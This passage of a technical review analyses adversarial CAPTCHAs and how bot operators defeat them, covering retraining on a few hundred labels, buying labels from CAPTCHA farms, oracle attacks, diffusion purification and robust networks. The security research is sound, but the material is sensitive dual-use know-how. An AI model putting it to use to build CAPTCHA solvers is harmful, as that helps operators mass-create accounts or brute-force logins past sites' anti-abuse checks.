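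In the sample challenge, the patches leave the important parts of each object visible, which random placement doesn't guarantee. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* that one of Pintor and colleagues' patches made ResNet-50 misclassify 39% of photographs when placed at random and 46% when placed over the object. A patch positioned to keep the object visible to people is therefore probably less effective than one in the security test.

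None of these figures measures success on whole challenges. Hitaj and colleagues assume that a bot would solve an unprotected challenge 80% of the time, because the networks classify single photographs with over 80% accuracy. If the bot had an independent 80% chance of classifying each of nine pictures correctly, it would pass only 13% of challenges. But deciding whether a picture shows a flagpole is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so the real baseline could be much higher.

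Each of 113 participants attempted ten challenges, with success rates of 96.5% for unrecognisable images, 86% for patches and 92.3% for the combination. Many said the strange images made the task easier because they could rule them out immediately. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that the combination is better for users than either technique alone, but in their study the success rate was highest for unrecognisable images alone. They report no solving times, and 72 of the participants were between 21 and 30.

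### Can a solver find the patch and cut it out?

If people can discard the strange images immediately, a program might learn to do the same. Hitaj and colleagues concede that a bot could use one classifier to remove the unrecognisable images and another to solve the rest. They propose adding ordinary adversarial perturbations to the clean photographs, but filters and retraining had already weakened this kind of noise.

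Nguyen and colleagues had tested something close to this bot six years earlier. They retrained AlexNet with an extra class for unrecognisable images, using 9,000 examples, and evolved new images against the retrained network. Its median confidence in the new images was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. On handwritten digits, the same approach failed even after 15 rounds, probably because evolved patterns are harder to tell from digits than from photographs. CAPTURE uses photographs, and its maker wouldn't have access to the bot's retrained network.

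Patches are also easy for software to detect. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested six methods that locate and neutralise patches. They used patches like those of Brown and colleagues, covering 14% of the picture, which made ResNet-50 classify it as "toaster" 99.1% of the time. Three of the methods lowered this to less than 3%, and the other three to between 33% and 47%. These figures don't show how often the network then classified the picture correctly.

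*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that blurs the parts of a picture that most influence the network's answer, without knowing the size or position of the patch. It restored the original answer for 94% to 96% of attacked images, but the patches covered only 1% to 3% of the picture, and the network had to choose among ten classes. Blurring a patch as large as CAPTURE's would remove a third of the picture. But people also have to recognise the object from the remaining two-thirds, and a solver's operator can train a network on photographs with similar gaps.

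*IPG* (2025) calls a comprehensive defence against patches an elusive goal, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports a lack of data for testing patch detectors. Neither problem is serious for a solver's operator, who has to deal with only one maker's patches. The operator can paste home-made patches onto ordinary photographs to get any number of training examples without labelling anything. A patch also works on any picture, so a maker will be tempted to reuse it, and reuse makes it recognisable.

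Dutta and Zhang designed nearly invisible patches that are much harder to find. After the same six removal methods, these patches still produced the chosen label in 79% to 100% of cases. But they computed each patch for a single image, with full access to the network it had to fool. A CAPTCHA maker would again have to guess which network the solver uses.

### Building a text challenge in two stages

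*Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, by Shao, Shi and colleagues, applies a similar idea to text. Thresholding had removed ordinary perturbations from plain black-and-white characters. The paper's scheme, Robust Text CAPTCHA, instead draws characters over pictures and changes both the characters and their surroundings.

The first stage composes the image:

1. Choose one of seven fonts, and draw the true character together with a false one. Each pixel of the true character appears with probability 0.9, and each pixel of the false one with probability 0.4, so that people read a nearly solid letter with a ghost of another behind it.
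2. Place the result on a background picture. The experiments used nine, and the maker can also rotate, blur or otherwise alter them.

No network is involved yet. In the second stage, the maker computes a perturbation on a substitute model, either VGG19 or ResNet50. It looks for the image x′ that

maximises Σₖ αₖ Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ · J(θ, shiftᵢⱼ(scaleₖ(x′)), y)

while no pixel differs from the composed image by more than ε = 0.1. The inner sum runs over small shifts of i and j pixels, with bell-shaped weights G that favour the smallest shifts. The outer sum runs over several scales with weights α. The perturbation therefore has to raise the loss even when the image moves or changes size slightly, which makes it less dependent on the exact features of one network.

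Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. Shao and colleagues assume that shifting the image only shifts its gradient, so they compute one gradient and blur it. If the gradient alternates between 3 and −3 from pixel to pixel along a row, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns it into zeros. If the sign changes only every three pixels, the blurred values have a magnitude of 3 in the middle of each group and 1.5 at its edges. The blur therefore removes fine patterns and keeps broad ones, which should also make the perturbation harder to remove by blurring than the fine waves in aCAPTCHA. The maker repeats this step ten times and adds a random shift in colour to make the challenges more varied.

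To test transfer, Shao and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet50 and showed single characters to other networks:

| Solver | Fast gradient sign, one step | Fast gradient sign, repeated | Robust Text CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 61% | 68% | 5% |
| AlexNet | 61% | 70% | 8% |
| GoogLeNet | 18% | 41% | 2% |
| VGG19 | 57% | 59% | 5% |
| DenseNet169 | 42% | 70% | 5% |

Repeating the ordinary method makes the perturbation transfer worse, presumably because the extra steps fit it more closely to ResNet50. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the second stage. The same five networks read 2% to 16% of characters without the ghost letters, compared with 19% to 33% without the perturbation.

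### Below one in a million

Shao and colleagues tested 16 deep networks, nine combinations of older classifiers and image features, and commercial text recognition from Baidu and Huawei. They trained the networks and older classifiers on 2,750 characters, 50 for each of the 55 letters and digits, without ghost letters or perturbations. They state that every model they list recognises fewer than one in a million challenges. The last two columns below give successes per million challenges.

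| Solver | Clean characters | Adversarial characters | Four characters | Six characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89% | 7.0% | 24 | 0.1 |
| DenseNet169 | 97% | 6.3% | 16 | 0.06 |
| Nearest neighbours with edge features | 57% | 5.9% | 12 | 0.04 |
| ResNet50 | 98% | 3.3% | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| LeNet | 88% | 3.0% | 0.8 | 0.0007 |
| GoogLeNet | 99% | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Huawei | 4% | 3.3% | 1.2 | 0.001 |

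Solvers' success rates on strings are calculated by raising their single-character rates to the fourth or sixth power, not measured by serving a million challenges. AlexNet's 24 per million, for example, is 0.0701⁴. Six of the eleven solvers in the paper's main table exceed one in a million at four characters, but all eleven fall below it at six.

These powers make a modest result look extraordinary. Random guessing gets 1.8% of characters right and passes a four-character challenge about once in nine million tries, even when the maker adds no perturbation. The pass rate also rises quickly as character accuracy improves. A solver that reads 20% of characters correctly passes 0.16% of four-character challenges, and one that reads 35% passes 1.5%, which is enough for the scheme to count as broken under Osadchy and colleagues' limit.

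Small measurement errors grow in the same way. The published single-character rates are all multiples of about 1/271, so the test probably used 271 characters, of which LeNet read eight. With such a small sample, LeNet's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.7%, or between 0.05 and 11 successes per million.

The commercial services add little evidence because they were poor at reading text on these backgrounds even before the maker perturbed it. Huawei's service read only 4% of the clean characters, and Baidu's read 19%.

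People on Amazon Mechanical Turk solved 91.25% of 400 four-character challenges, taking 8.5 seconds on average. They had the most trouble with the letter "l", which they often read as "i". If errors are independent between characters, people would solve about 87% of six-character challenges. At that length, every solver in the table has a success rate below one in a million.

### Adversarial training and filters

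The solvers so far had learned only from clean characters. Shao and colleagues also adversarially trained five networks, and separately tried 15 standard image filters with normally trained networks. The last column below shows the better of the two results raised to the fourth power.

| Solver | Original rate per character | After adversarial training | With the best filter | Four-character successes per million |
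|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7.0% | 17.7% | 11.1% | 984 |
| DenseNet169 | 6.3% | 4.4% | 17.7% | 984 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.3% | 114 |
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 43 |
| VGG19 (substitute) | 0% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 4 |

Shao and colleagues say filters such as Gaussian blur help solvers only slightly. Blurring nearly triples DenseNet169's success rate per character, which raises its success rate on four-character challenges more than 60-fold, to about 0.1%. That is still low enough for the scheme to meet every limit on solver success in the literature except the limit of 1 in 10,000. But no test combined a filter with adversarial training.

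The adversarial training also used examples that differed from the challenges. The networks learned from fast-gradient-sign perturbations of at most 16, apparently out of 255 grey levels, while the challenges contained perturbations of up to about 25. The training images also lacked the challenges' ghost letters and colour shifts. Shao and colleagues say these differences neutralise the training. They have since published their code, so an operator could train on images like those in the challenges.

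### A solver trained on hand-labelled challenges

An operator without the code can collect challenges from the site and have people label them. Shao and colleagues write that earlier work had not addressed this. However, Shi, Ji and colleagues had already trained a solver on 100,000 labelled adversarial challenges.

Shao and colleagues trained six networks on 1,000 labelled examples. These networks read single characters, so the training set apparently had only about 18 examples of each letter or digit. The maker then switched to four new background pictures and generated new challenges with the same method, without computing perturbations against the retrained networks. The table gives success rates per character.

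| Solver | Training images | New background 1 | New background 2 | New background 3 | New background 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100% | 21.6% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 98.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DenseNet169 | 100% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG19 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

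Shao and colleagues conclude that the maker can defeat a retrained solver just by changing the backgrounds. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never tested the retrained networks on new challenges with the old backgrounds. An operator would care most about that result, since a site would keep serving such challenges until it noticed the retraining.

It is also unclear why the networks failed. AlexNet and DenseNet169 fit their training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had probably memorised the examples. With only 18 examples per character, they might have done so even without a perturbation. VGG19 failed to learn even its training images, so its result is no evidence that the CAPTCHA works.

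LeNet, one of the two networks that did learn something useful, had a per-character rate of 21.6% on the first new background, up from 3.0% in the original test. That equals a rate of 0.22% for four-character challenges, which is nearly 3,000 times its original result but still well below 1.5%.

The large differences between backgrounds also make the calculation for whole strings unreliable. LeNet's average over the four backgrounds is 7.6%, which would give 33 successes per million four-character challenges. But if all four characters in a challenge share a background, LeNet passes 0.216⁴ of the challenges with the first background and almost none of the others, for an average of 546 per million. An operator who requests a new challenge whenever a difficult background appears would do better still.

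One thousand labels is also very few. One person could produce them in about 35 minutes by solving 250 four-character challenges at the speed of the Mechanical Turk workers. The operator could collect new labels whenever the background changes, perhaps for one of the solvers designed since 2018 to learn a changed scheme from few labels. Alternatively, the operator could use the published code to place characters on thousands of different pictures and train the solver to ignore the background.

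## From 2018: Solvers that relearn a changed CAPTCHA from few labelled examples

Shao and colleagues retrained six solvers on 1,000 labelled challenges, but most failed again when the CAPTCHA's maker changed the backgrounds. Such a change protects a site only until the solvers' operators retrain them. From 2018 onwards, several groups reduced the number of labelled examples needed for retraining to about 500. Three of their solvers were tested only on ordinary distortion, such as overlapping letters, hollow fonts and crossing lines. A fourth, from 2020, targets adversarial CAPTCHAs.

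### Learning from imitations

Labels are expensive because people have to type them, but a program that draws its own text already knows the answer. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, used this to train solvers for 11 text schemes that popular websites were using at the time. For each scheme, the method works as follows:

1. The operator describes the scheme's visible features, such as its fonts and the angle of its letters, and a drawing program produces rough imitations. A generator network then adjusts their pixels, while a discriminator network tries to tell them from 500 real challenges. Training stops when the discriminator catches no more than 5% of the imitations.
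2. Another network learns to remove lines and background from 20,000 imitations, each of which exists in a version with them and a version without.
3. A solver based on LeNet, the same small network that Shi and colleagues used, learns to read 200,000 clean imitations.
4. People label the 500 real challenges, and the solver trains on them too. This last step, called fine-tuning, keeps the solver's early layers as they are and adjusts only the later ones.

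The generator and discriminator together form a generative adversarial network. If D(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to x being an imitation, it learns by minimising

−Σᵢ log D(xᵢ) − Σⱼ log(1 − D(yⱼ))

where the xᵢ are imitations and the yⱼ are real challenges. The generator pushes the other way, by making images to which the discriminator gives a low D. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks and has nothing to do with adversarial perturbations.

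On Wikipedia's scheme, the solver passed 7% of real challenges after training on imitations alone and 78% after fine-tuning. On an old reCAPTCHA text scheme, it reached about the same accuracy as people, 87.4%. According to Ye and colleagues, an earlier neural solver would have needed 2.3 million labelled images to do as well. One person can label 500 challenges in under two hours, so labelling 2.3 million would take up to 9,200 hours.

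The time needed to build a solver fell less than the labour. Collecting the 500 images took up to two hours, training the generator took about two days, and training the solver took another five hours on four graphics cards. Fine-tuning took less than five minutes. A CAPTCHA maker who changed the whole scheme in 2018 could expect at least two days of protection against this solver, even if the solver's operator noticed the change immediately.

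The solver does poorly when the generator can't imitate a scheme well. Google's text scheme used unusual fonts and heavy distortion, which the generator couldn't reproduce well. The solver passed none of Google's challenges before fine-tuning and only 3% afterwards, which is enough to break the scheme by Bursztein's 1% limit but not by the 5% limit.

Adversarial perturbations could cause the same difficulty. They differ from one image to the next and depend on a substitute model that the generator has no access to, so an imitation may look right to a person but lack the pattern that fools the solver. An operator who knows how the maker computes the perturbations can more easily add real ones to home-made text.

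In *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas* (2020), a longer version of their work, Ye, Tang and colleagues added imperceptible perturbations to the challenges and found that these greatly reduced their own solver's success rate. For a site, the success rate after retraining on another 500 labelled challenges matters more, because the solver is designed to be easy to retrain.

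### Imitations that can be turned back

Pairs of images make it easy to train a network that converts one style into another, but an operator has no pairs of rough imitations and real challenges that show the same text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs*, used a method that works without them. It needs 1,000 rough imitations and 1,000 real challenges in no particular order, and trains two generators at once. G turns an imitation x into something that looks real, and F turns a real challenge y into something that looks like an imitation. Besides fooling their discriminators, they have to keep this quantity small:

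average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. In words, an image that goes through both generators should come back nearly unchanged.

The round trip helps keep the labels correct. Suppose the drawing program writes "7KR2" and G returns a realistic picture of "8KR2". The image would pass the discriminator, but a solver trained on it with the label "7KR2" would learn to read an 8 as a 7. F could not recover the original 7 from this image, so the round trip would fail and training would discourage the change.

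The solver reads the whole string at once, like advCAPTCHA's substitute model, and needs no separate clean-up. After training only on these imitations, it passed between 22.4% and 88.4% of real challenges on ten websites. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 100 labelled challenges, checked which characters it still misread, labelled 100 more challenges containing similar characters, and repeated this until they had labelled 500. The first 100 helped most on Wikipedia's scheme, raising the success rate from 26.6% to 75.1%. The next 400 raised it to 87.5%.

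These label counts are too low, because the method also needs another 500 labelled challenges to find out which characters the solver misreads. Fine-tuning on 100 labels therefore takes 600 in total, and fine-tuning on 500 takes 1,000. Even the solver without fine-tuning depended on labels, because Li and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images from Weibo, a Chinese social network, to work out which characters its CAPTCHAs never show. Producing 1,000 labels still takes only about four hours, and an earlier solver needed 8,000 for a similar success rate on Weibo.

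They observed that the CAPTCHA scheme of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, contained only about 4,500 different images. An attacker could label all of them once and then look up the answers. Perturbing the images would not prevent this, because looking up an identical file involves no recognition. A maker of adversarial CAPTCHAs therefore has to keep computing new perturbed challenges, so the speed of the perturbation method matters.

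### Learning from challenges without labels

Anyone who visits a site can collect its challenges, and only the labels cost money. *3E-Solver* (2022), by Deng, Zhao and colleagues, used semi-supervised learning, training on 500 labelled challenges and 5,000 unlabelled ones from each scheme.

Two copies of the solver, a teacher and a student, look at the same unlabelled challenge. The teacher sees it with slight alterations and the student with heavy ones. If the teacher is at least 95% confident in its reading, the student learns that reading as though it were a correct label. If the teacher is less confident but still above a lower threshold, the student learns to match its probabilities instead. Below that threshold, the challenge contributes nothing. The student also learns from the 500 real labels, and after each step the teacher's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the student's parameters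 θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, usually with α = 0.999

The teacher is thus an average of many recent versions of the student, which makes its readings steadier.

With the number of labels fixed at 500, unlabelled challenges made a very large difference:

| Unlabelled challenges | Google | Microsoft | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 45.1% | 62.7% |
| 500 | 26.3% | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.7% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
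| 3,000 | 61.7% | 94.7% | 87.9% |
| 5,000 | 76.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |

The next table compares the three solvers on schemes that at least two of the groups tested. Each arrow points from the success rate before fine-tuning on 500 real challenges to the rate after.

| Scheme | Ye and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7% → 78% | 26.6% → 87.5% | 98.5% |
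| Sina | 40.6% → 52.6% | 85.0% → 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Weibo | 4.7% → 44% | 79.8% → 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Microsoft | 36.6% → 69.6% | 22.4% → 33.8% | 96.4% |
| Google | 0% → 3% | not tested | 76.4% |

The groups collected their images in different years, and the sites may have changed their schemes in between, so small differences mean little. Li and colleagues' low figure for Microsoft comes from a scheme with two rows of text in several decorative fonts. Even so, by 2022, roughly two hours of labelling were enough to break every scheme in the table most of the time.

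### Would the same training work on perturbed challenges?

None of these three tests included adversarial perturbations, and there are two reasons why the results may not carry over.

3E-Solver depends on confident readings usually being correct. This is reasonable for ordinary distortion, where a solver tends to have low confidence in letters it can't recognize, but adversarial perturbations can make a network confidently wrong. In DeepCAPTCHA, a network classified a perturbed image of a sheepdog as a "tandem bicycle" with a confidence of 0.98, which would pass 3E-Solver's 95% threshold and become a false label. A solver that the perturbation already fools could then train on its own mistakes, unless the 500 correct labels first make it accurate enough.

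The other reason is that fine-tuning leaves the solver's early layers unchanged. Li and colleagues adjust only the last layer, and Ye and colleagues only the later ones, because a few hundred labels are too few to retrain a whole network safely. This works well with ordinary distortion, since the early layers can already detect strokes and edges. But a perturbation changes the early layers' output, and fine-tuning can only change how the later layers process it.

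That may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since Li, Xie and colleagues' small network had recovered most of the right answers from a fooled network's final scores alone. But it presumably learned from far more than 500 examples, because telling 1,000 classes apart takes at least several examples of each.

### Retraining when accuracy drops

Na, Park and colleagues (2020), in *CAPTCHAs Are Still in Danger*, built a solver to get past adversarial CAPTCHAs. They let the perturbations fool it and then retrained it, instead of trying to make it immune in advance.

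The site's response to each answer shows whether the solver was right. When the solver's accuracy drops, people label a small number of recent challenges that contain the perturbation, and the solver trains on them. In this process, called incremental learning, training continues from the solver's existing parameters, so the solver only has to learn what has changed. The operator repeats the process whenever accuracy falls again.

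Alsuhibany reports that Na and colleagues' solver reached high accuracy from a small amount of data and bypassed existing defences on one text scheme and one image scheme. This is the most direct evidence that retraining on little data works on perturbed challenges as well as on ordinary distortion. But the evidence covers only two schemes and the defences of mid-2020. advCAPTCHA, whose maker updates its perturbations in response to solvers, appeared at a conference that November, less than three months after the solver was presented.

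The method does not require knowing how the maker computes the perturbation, so it avoids the obstacle that Shi and colleagues had relied on. An operator who trains on challenges from the site itself always trains on the perturbations that the site uses.

A bot operator can also detect a strong perturbation quickly. advCAPTCHA's best perturbation setting lowered the bots' success rate from 76% to 36%. If the operator infers such a drop whenever the site accepts eight or fewer of 15 answers, the false-alarm and miss rates are each about 5%. Detecting a drop from 76% to 70% with the same reliability would take about 600 answers, but a drop that small would hardly protect the site.

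advCAPTCHA's maker uses the bots' wrong answers to make its substitute model more like their solvers, while the bots' operator uses the same answers to decide when to retrain. The maker needs the bots to keep failing to learn from them, but the operator can retrain after a few failures.

The number of labels a solver needs probably depends on the perturbation. Hossen and colleagues gained nine percentage points from 500 noisy reCAPTCHA images, while the solver in Shi, Ji and colleagues' offline test still passed only 43% of challenges after 100,000 labels. That 43% is little comfort to a site, since the solver would be a threat even at a lower pass rate.

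### Where the labels come from

Services that use people to solve CAPTCHAs are the simplest source of labels. The security company Kaspersky calls them CAPTCHA farms. Firecrawl, which sells tools for collecting data from websites, says CAPTCHA-solving services typically charge $1 to $3 per thousand challenges.

| Labels | Used for | Cost at $1 to $3 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Fine-tuning a solver on one scheme | $0.50–1.50 |
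| 10,000 | As many images as DeepCAPTCHA's retraining test used | $10–30 |
| 100,000 | As many as advCAPTCHA's offline test used | $100–300 |
| 2.3 million | An older reCAPTCHA solver | $2,300–6,900 |

Osadchy and colleagues had considered the cost of human labels an advantage for the CAPTCHA's maker. At these prices, that cost stops only operators to whom a few hundred dollars matters. Computing time and the work of someone who can train a network probably cost more than the labels.

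Some of the labels will be wrong, since Firecrawl puts human solvers' accuracy on standard image CAPTCHAs at 90% to 95%. Ye and colleagues had three people label each challenge and kept only the challenges on which all three agreed, which would triple the price. An operator can also submit the worker's answer to the site and keep only the answers that the site accepts. The label then costs nothing extra, because the operator has already paid to get through the challenge.

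The same prices apply to operators who give up on solvers and pay to have every challenge solved. According to Firecrawl, they would wait about 10 seconds for simple text and more than a minute for complicated images, whereas 3E-Solver reads a challenge in 17 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Trying a million passwords would cost $1,000 to $3,000, which may be too much, but someone who opens a few hundred accounts to sell them can afford to pay for the challenges.

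A solver can learn the correct labels from the CAPTCHA service's own responses, a method that Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno call an "oracle attack" in *All About Uncertainties and Traps*. They developed statistical attacks of this kind against a scheme that Kwon and Cha had designed to prevent them.

Bostik, Horak and colleagues, in *Semi-supervised deep learning approach to break common CAPTCHAs*, trained a solver without any human labels. Their program guessed, kept the correct answers, and trained on those. After six rounds of fine-tuning, the solver read 80% of five-digit challenges correctly. A random guess at five digits is right once in 100,000 tries, so the first labels take a great many attempts, but later ones take fewer as the solver improves.

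For an adversarial CAPTCHA, the number of attempts depends on how well the perturbation works before any retraining. Collecting 500 confirmed labels would take:

| Starting success rate | Example | Attempts for 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Bots on the live site after advCAPTCHA's last update | About 4,200 |
| 1.5% | The limit set by Osadchy and colleagues | About 33,000 |
| 0.0024% | AlexNet on four-character Robust Text CAPTCHA | About 21 million |

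If a perturbation still lets one answer in eight through, the solver's operator can therefore use the accepted answers as labels for retraining. A perturbation as strong as the last one removes this source of labels, so the operator has to pay people for them instead. The site could also accept some wrong answers on purpose to give the operator false labels, but every such answer lets a bot in.

Alsuhibany notes that most attacks on adversarial CAPTCHAs rely on real challenges downloaded from the site, and recommends research into how to prevent the downloads. Limiting the number of challenges per visitor would slow down an attacker who needs 5,000 unlabelled images more than one who needs 500 labelled ones. It can't prevent collection entirely, because a site has to show its challenges to every potential customer.

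### Solvers that fail until someone retrains them

An operator can do all of this after noticing a change, but until then a trained solver is often fragile. Ousat, Schafir and colleagues tested 14 open-source solvers for text CAPTCHAs and found that most of them often failed on schemes they hadn't learned, including simple ones. Ye and colleagues' solver also did poorly before fine-tuning, passing 4.7% of Weibo's challenges after training on 200,000 images made to look like them.

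The solvers are also less general than the word "generic" in their papers suggests. Ye and colleagues train a separate solver for each scheme and, where the number of characters varies, one for each length. Someone has to describe each new scheme's features and find similar fonts before the drawing program can imitate it. A CAPTCHA maker with several schemes in reserve could make an operator repeat that work after each switch, and many operators who only downloaded a solver wouldn't know how to do it.

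When a site only adds a perturbation to its CAPTCHA, most of this work is unnecessary because the fonts, layout and characters stay the same. An operator can skip the imitations and go straight to labelling and fine-tuning. Based on Ye and colleagues' timings, that would reduce the delay from more than two days to about four hours, if 500 labels are enough.

Changing the whole scheme may not keep working reliably either. Ousat and colleagues also found that a program with a pre-trained solver could solve more than 20% of unseen CAPTCHAs in one attempt, well above every limit in the literature. An operator with such a solver may therefore get through a new scheme before any retraining. The operator would then need labels mainly for changes that specifically fool the network, as adversarial perturbations are meant to do. Purification is meant to make even those labels unnecessary.

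## 2018–2026: Purification and robust models in the solver's hands

Fine-tuning helps a solver's operator only after a site starts serving a new perturbation. General research on robust recognition offers methods that work earlier, because the owners of other recognition systems, such as those for faces, also have no labelled examples of the next attack. The operator can clean the image first or use a network that perturbations fool less easily. Most of the evidence comes from the standard image sets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rather than from CAPTCHAs. CIFAR-10's photographs are only 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes.

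### From filters to diffusion purification

The simplest methods are input transformations, such as the median filter that failed on DeepCAPTCHA and the thresholding that worked on handwritten digits. Xu and colleagues point out that their main limitation is that a filter covering a larger area removes more of the perturbation but also more of the content. Some filters only hurt the solvers, such as one that picks out edges, which lowered their success rates in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*.

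Purification replaces the fixed formula with a generative model that has learned what clean images look like. Early versions used generative adversarial networks, the technique with which Ye and colleagues imitated CAPTCHAs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

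1. Add random noise to the perturbed image, enough to drown fine detail but not the main shapes.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

xₜ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

where x′ is the perturbed image, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number a sets the amount of noise, from none at a = 1 to nothing but noise at a = 0.

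With a = 0.9, a perturbation of four grey levels out of 255 (0.031 on this scale) shrinks to 0.030, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times as much. The outline of a sheepdog survives because it extends over thousands of pixels. The diffusion model then fills in the fine detail from what it has learned about photographs, so the new detail is unlikely to contain the perturbation.

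Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes clean and perturbed images statistically easier to tell apart, but their theorem doesn't establish how similar the images become. In the example, someone who had both versions of a 224 × 224 colour image could still easily tell which one was under the noise, because 150,000 small changes add up. Purification therefore works only if the perturbation doesn't also mislead the diffusion model.

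*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) calls the choice of noise level essential because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the object. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still calls the best number of steps difficult to find. Choosing these settings is easier against a CAPTCHA than in a laboratory test because the site accepts or rejects every answer, so the solver's operator can try several noise levels and keep the one that gets the most answers accepted.

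On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy on perturbed photographs was up to 7.68 percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Its lead grew to as much as 36 points on kinds of perturbation that those networks had not been trained on. The second result matters more to a solver's operator who doesn't know how the CAPTCHA maker computes its noise.

Purification takes longer as the number of denoising steps grows. This is the usual objection to it, and *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls it a critical bottleneck for practical use. The delay is less of a problem for a CAPTCHA solver, which can take several seconds over a challenge because people do too.

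A more serious difficulty is that the diffusion model must suit the images. *CoDefend* (2025), which purifies images for models that combine images and language, found that a standard diffusion model could not purify them reliably without fine-tuning. Models trained on photographs should suit photographic CAPTCHAs fairly well, but a text scheme would need a purifier trained on clean text in the same style. A site that perturbs every challenge never shows clean text, but the solver's operator can generate some, and training a purifier doesn't require labels.

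### Training against the worst perturbation

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, while adversarial training makes the classifier itself more robust. An operator can do this before seeing a single challenge, on any collection of labelled photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues' version used one gradient step per image. In 2017, Madry and colleagues stated the aim more generally, as two nested problems:

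minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where every pixel of the perturbation δ must lie between −ε and ε. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network. The outer problem is to adjust the network's parameters θ so that even this perturbation does little. If training succeeds, the network resists every perturbation up to that size, whatever method produced it.

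Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. This method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and, after each step, moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. If a step raised a pixel's total change from 7/255 to 9/255, the method would reduce it to 8/255.

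The ten steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, offers many of them for download, so most operators can avoid this training. It ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives results for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on CIFAR-10, and for four ImageNet networks that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) chose for their high robustness in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

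| Image set | Largest change per pixel | Network | Correct on clean images | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

An accuracy of 62.3% under AutoAttack is excellent for a solver, and it probably understates what the solver would achieve on real CAPTCHAs. AutoAttack computes each perturbation against the network being tested, while a CAPTCHA maker has only a substitute model to work with.

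If DeepCAPTCHA's noise changed each pixel by at most four grey levels (4/255), a solver that used Swin-L and guessed when none of the twelve pictures matched the network's label would pass one challenge about 65% of the time and two about 43% of the time. DeepCAPTCHA exceeds that limit at its first step, which apparently moves pixels by five grey levels, so these rates apply only to fainter noise.

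### Why a broken defence can still serve a solver

Many defences looked strong when published but failed soon afterwards. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke many of them with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account when computing the perturbation. Attackers commonly replace a defence that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, as Zhang and colleagues did for thresholding, and average over many runs when a defence is random.

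Diffusion purification was harder to attack in this way. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), earlier adaptive attacks failed because the gradient vanishes or explodes over so many steps, computing it takes a lot of memory, and the added noise differs on every run. It presents an attack that overcomes these obstacles. *ADBM* (2024) then found that the adaptive tests of DiffPure had been too weak, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a comprehensive evaluation that reached the same conclusion about diffusion purification in general. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attacks can break diffusion purification by following the gradient through all the denoising steps.

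A defence that fails against an adaptive attack may still work well for a CAPTCHA solver. The failure is serious for the owner of a face-recognition system, because an attacker can study the defence and then choose the image. But a CAPTCHA maker has to fix the image first, and the solver's operator then decides how to process it. If one purifier fails, the operator can use another, change the noise level, or purify the same image ten times and take the most common label.

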